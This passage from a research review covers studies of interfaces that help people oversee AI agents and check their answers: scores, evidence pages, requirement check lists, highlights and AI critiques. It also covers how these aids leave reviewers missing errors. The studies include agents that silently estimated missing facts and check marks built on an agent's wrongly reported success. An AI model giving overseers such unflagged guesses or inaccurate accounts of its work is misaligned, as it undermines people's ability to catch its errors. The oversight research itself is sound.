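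The diagram of steps left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links for 31.8 percent of answers and ran searches for 24.7 percent, compared with 55.7 and 34.2 percent in the group without scores. The exact size of the drop in link use is doubtful, because a second analysis in the same paper gives click rates of 11.8 percent for right answers and 20.4 percent for wrong ones, which can't average to 31.8. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. Twelve people who saw the diagram said they had not verified answers, compared with five who saw one score and four who saw shaded words.

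On a five-point scale, participants' average confidence in their own answers fell from 4.25 without scores to 4.09 with a single score and 3.96 with the diagram. It didn't change significantly with word shading, although those participants agreed with the AI more often.

Better scores might have produced better results. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, to match what current systems could show. They also produced the scores in different ways for different displays, so the experiment compares whole designs that a company might offer, not just levels of detail.

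### Interfaces that link an answer to its evidence

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records of AI agents browsing the web and found that the agents took about 12 steps per task, only about three of which mattered for verifying the answer. Their system, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages that mattered, reopens them as live pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the relevant passages.

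In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched Highland Park. A HANSEL user can see the wrong location, correct it on the same page and get the right list. Zhang and colleagues had 14 people check eight answers each, alternating between HANSEL and a standard display with source links. Half of the answers were wrong. Both displays included the agent's step-by-step record.

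Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The first used the standard display, which lists every action. On a question about annual passes for an aquarium, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six people who encountered this error noticed it.

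The second study tested shorter summaries. People caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text with citations, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

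In the bus example, a flowchart would show that the agent looked up the longest route and a bus's range and compared the two, which is a sensible procedure. A list of assumptions might include the error itself, "The range figure also holds in winter", but only if the agent identified this as an assumption it was making.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into the interface and linked each item to highlighted passages in the agent's record. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it lacked the information, and a red cross meant it had contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Two answers in each set were wrong.

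A simpler aid is colored highlighting. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to highlight the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. They then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct, allowing at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same kind of answers with them removed. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

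| Study | Display | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Average confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Standard | 233 | 54% | 4.17 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Requirements and assumptions | 221 | 54% | 4.60 |
| HANSEL | Standard | 168 | 61% | 4.82 |
| HANSEL | Live evidence pages | 130 | 68% | 6.05 |
| HoT | Plain reasoning | 62 | 72% | – |
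| HoT | Highlighted reasoning | 47 | 55% | – |

*The times for HANSEL include only tasks that people completed correctly.*

All three aids saved time, but none clearly helped people catch more errors. In the agent-oversight study, participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each interface, judging from the published averages. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 percent with the standard interface to 77.1 percent with the new one only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the standard interface and none with the new one.

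People who found an error took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271. But people who missed one were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7 instead of 3.64. These confidence averages are rough estimates because each comes from 11 missed errors. The check marks may have contributed to the higher confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green mark. One participant said the check mark made the system seem completely confident.

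HANSEL's result is a little better, but participants caught just two more errors out of 28, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy did. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without asking whether those actions were right.

HANSEL users also completed half of their successful checks without leaving the interface, compared with 5 percent for users of the standard display. This saves time if the interface shows all the relevant evidence, but HANSEL left out about 14 percent of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

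With highlighted reasoning, students accepted more of the right answers (84.5 percent, compared with 78.8) but also many more of the wrong ones (45 percent, compared with 28). Someone who wants to find errors would therefore do better without the highlights. By these figures, highlights still improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about one answer in four is wrong. If one in ten is wrong, accuracy rises from 78 to 82 percent, which is why Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to help in practice.

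### Highlights that mark the error itself

Highlights can be very effective when they mark the inconsistency. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 90 people rated ten statements, four of them wrong, about visitors to a shopping website.

One group saw only the statements, and another also saw the computer code behind them. A third saw the steps of the analysis in plain form, with any mismatch between the statement and the analysis in red. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), the average ratings were:

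| What people saw | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statements and code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statements, analysis steps and red highlighting | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. The red highlighting reversed this. However, the experimenters had inserted the errors themselves, and they highlighted every error and no correct statements. The experiment therefore shows that people believe an accurate warning. A real checker would miss some errors and flag some true claims, and people may react differently once they have seen it make these mistakes. The ratings also don't show whether people could correct the errors or made better decisions.

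### AI critiques

A critique names a specific fault, which the reader can then confirm or dismiss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw its critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques helped with both naturally occurring flaws and those that people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries.

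In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, which it trained on programs containing planted bugs. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and critics that search harder for problems tend to report more that don't exist. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than it did alone, but Jain and colleagues point out that these teams did no better overall. The critiques therefore raised people's performance to about the critic's level, which is less useful when the critic misses the error that matters.

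Jain and colleagues also tried something close to a pair of critics. They showed one group of workers two arguments from the fact-checker side by side, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help even when the AI's usual verdict was right, and these workers did significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. The test is weak evidence of what trained critics could do, because they had not trained the model to argue both sides. The two arguments were also twice as long as any other aid, so many workers may have ignored them.

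The DeepFact study had more encouraging results, perhaps because its specialists judged each claim before seeing the AI agent's reasons, and had to reconsider only those where they disagreed with the agent. The study didn't test these two features separately.

### Why readers miss errors in text that looks checked

The simplest explanation is that people stop sooner when an aid saves them effort. The students in the highlighting experiment had two minutes for each answer but used an average of 62 seconds without highlights and 47 with them, so they usually stopped with time left to look for an error.

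Saved effort can't explain everything, though. In the agent-oversight study, people who missed an error spent nearly as long with the new interface as with the standard one (234 and 252 seconds), but they were considerably more confident with the new one. In the study of medical questions, word shading raised agreement without significantly changing how long people took. How an answer looks seems to affect people's judgment even when it barely changes the time they spend on it.

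An aid also directs readers' attention, so its effect depends on where it points. Ten of the 14 participants in the HANSEL study said that highlights drew their attention to relevant evidence. But the highlights Nguyen and colleagues tested mark facts that an answer takes from the question. If an answer gets every fact right but combines them wrongly, the highlights draw attention to the parts that are right. Similarly, participants in the agent-oversight study often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere in the process.

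Readers may also infer that text without a warning has passed a check, which could be one reason word shading made people accept more wrong answers. Unshaded words look safe, but the lack of shading means only that the model gave them a high probability. The interface also let people raise the threshold for shading, so someone who found the red distracting could remove most of it. Readers could make the same mistake about the ambiguous sentences that Claimify leaves out.

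In the bus example, this inference does harm when the checker fails to mark claim 7. Suppose the checker marks four of the 12 claims as doubtful, and the councillor uses all three checks on marked claims. The councillor then has a 3/4 chance of checking claim 7 if it is marked, but no chance if it isn't. Choosing three of the 12 claims at random would give a 1/4 chance.

A checker that marked four claims at random would include claim 7 a third of the time, so on average it would neither help nor hurt. A checker better than random will help with most errors. But a checker that tends to miss the same errors as the agent is, like a bad ranking, worse than having no checker.

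The councillor could limit this risk by using one of the three checks on an unmarked claim. The councillor's chance of checking claim 7 would then fall from 75 to 50 percent if the checker had marked it, but rise from zero to 12.5 percent if it hadn't.

An experimenter could test how much readers trust text because it has no warning. The test would plant errors in both marked and unmarked text, then compare how often readers find each kind with how often they find the same errors when nothing is marked. If readers found fewer of the errors in unmarked text when other text was marked than when nothing was, the warnings would be making them less vigilant.

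An interface could also show what the software has not checked or could not find. One participant in the agent-oversight study preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other summaries seemed unjustifiably confident. In the bus report, a line reading "Winter range: not found" would lead the councillor to claim 7. The agent could write that line only if it had looked for a winter figure and noticed that none of its sources gave one.
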